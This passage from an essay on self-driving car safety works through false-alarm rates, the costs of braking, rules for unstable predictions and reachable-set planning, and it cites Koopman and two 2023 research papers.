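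Koopman likewise argues that nobody can catch every rare case, so the practical question is whether a company can catch enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks doing so is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Waymo's injury record suggests that the remaining risk is already well below that of human drivers, at least where its cars operate now. Koopman worries that expanding to more cities and driving more miles will expose the cars to more rare cases.

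*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* criticizes safety standards for their emphasis on reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards, an approach that works less well on open roads, where nobody can identify all the hazards.

### When preparing for everything means constant braking

Collecting examples of a situation does not guarantee that the software will learn to handle it. Koopman cites the Austin school district's attempt to help Waymo with school buses as a sign that more training may not fix a problem. He speculates that when developers train a single system to do everything from processing sensor data to driving, it is hard to know which new data would correct a recurring error. Developers can sometimes add a fixed rule instead, but only where the right response is always the same, as it is for a stopped school bus.

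The larger objection to the third premise is about false alarms. When a dangerous behavior is rare, even an accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 pedestrians near a car's path steps out in front of it. The software correctly flags 99 percent of those who are about to step out and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. These rates are invented, since developers don't publish theirs. For every million pedestrians the car passes:

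| | Step out | Do not step out |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the software | 99 | 9,999 |

There are about 101 false alarms for each real one. A car that passes 500 pedestrians an hour would brake unnecessarily about five times an hour and encounter someone who steps into the road only once every 20 hours.

If the errors are independent, requiring the software to flag a person twice, 0.2 seconds apart, would still catch about 98 of the 100 but wrongly flag only about 100 others. A car at 25 mph travels about seven feet during that delay. In practice, the cause of the first error will often produce the same error again, so the improvement would be smaller. Uber's action suppression was a cruder version of the same idea, with a one-second delay.

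The false alarms matter less if the first response is mild. Suppose a car that waits for a clearer sign still avoids 999 of every 1,000 people who step out, and the remaining collision causes an average of $1 million in harm. Responding at the first flag would then save an average of $1,000 for each person who steps out. Only about 1 in 102 flagged people does, so the average saving per flag is just under $10.

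Easing off the accelerator might cost 10 cents in lost time, so it is worth doing at every flag. But if 1 in 200 emergency stops causes a rear-end crash with $20,000 of harm, each stop costs $100 on average, about ten times what it saves.

In most of the crashes, a mild response would have been enough if it had come early. This supports the third premise well, but the time taken by many precautions can add up. One that takes four seconds an hour is trivial, but 900 of them would take the whole hour. The total stays low because cars have only a few useful precautions, mainly slowing down, moving over and waiting, and each covers many kinds of behavior at once. A car that slows down beside a school is better prepared for a running child, a cyclist and an opening door.

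### Rules that need no list

If a few responses cover most behaviors, a developer may not need to list every behavior. The car could slow down whenever its predictions are unstable or turn out wrong, even if it can't identify the cause. In a 2018 post, Koopman calls for something similar, a way for the vehicle to detect when it encounters a surprise.

Human drivers also slow down when something seems odd. Koopman describes doing this after seeing a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a thin cable leash that Koopman had not been able to see. Driving between the person and the dog would have snagged the leash.

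This rule would probably have helped in Tempe, where the predictions for Herzberg kept switching while the car could still have stopped. In San Francisco, the predictions for the pedestrian seemed sound until the Nissan hit her. They then failed all at once, but the robotaxi still had time to brake.

The rule does not help when the software is confident in a wrong prediction. Zoox's software overestimated the chance that the other car would pull out, and the first sign of the error may have been that car stopping. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in exactly the cases it was not trained for. The rule also does not help when there is no prediction to become unstable, as with the girl in Santa Monica, who was hidden.

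Overconfidence also limits how much remote workers can help, because a car that does not detect a problem will not request help. Even after a request, a person may need tens of seconds to understand the scene. Remote help is therefore useful once a car has stopped, but too slow to prevent a collision two seconds away.

Slowing for every unstable prediction would also make the car slow too often in dense traffic. Suppose the prediction for each road user is unstable for 1 second in every 100. If the car is tracking 50 road users and their predictions fail independently, at least one is unstable about 39 percent of the time. If instability is ten times rarer, the figure falls to 5 percent, and counting only the five road users who could reach the car's path soon lowers it further to about half a percent. The rule is therefore practical only if predictions are rarely unstable and the car ignores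 road users who couldn't reach its path soon.

A stricter rule would ignore predictions and plan for any physically possible movement. In engineering terms, the reachable set is every position someone could reach within a given time. If a pedestrian can run at 3 meters per second in any direction, the set is a circle whose radius grows by 3 meters every second, and the car must always be able to stop before entering it.

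A pedestrian standing in plain view 2 meters from the car's path would then limit the car to about 5 mph, the same speed that is safe when a hidden child runs out at that distance. Driving past a mile of crowded sidewalk would take nearly 12 minutes, compared with 2.4 minutes at 25 mph. If the pedestrian were 1.5 meters or less from the path, the car could not move at all, because the pedestrian could cover that distance in the half second before the brakes act.

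Taken literally, the rule would ban driving on most two-way streets. An oncoming car that would pass with a meter to spare could swerve across that gap in about 0.6 seconds, and the automated vehicle could not prevent the collision by stopping.

Researchers have tried to make these sets smaller. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives the example of two automated cars approaching a pedestrian on a crosswalk. Conventional methods overestimate where the pedestrian could go by so much that neither car can proceed. The paper instead uses recordings of pedestrians to calculate a smaller set based on what the person seems to be doing.

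The planner in *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) considers every direction a pedestrian might take along a map of connected paths, but limits the possibilities by assuming that pedestrians are rational and follow the rules of the road. The paper calls this assumption "somewhat strict". It lets the car make progress, but the safety guarantee does not cover someone who crosses where signs prohibit it or who is thrown into the lane by another car.

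Both methods save time by bringing back assumptions about what people do, and those assumptions can have gaps of their own. A developer can also keep the full range of possible movements and give up the guarantee. The car would then slow down somewhat near a crowded sidewalk and brake hard only when there is evidence that someone is stepping out. Driving at 20 mph instead of 25 adds 18 seconds over half a mile but cuts the stopping distance from 48 feet to about 33, so the car could stop for a person who steps out 40 feet ahead. At 25 mph, it would hit them at about 13 mph.
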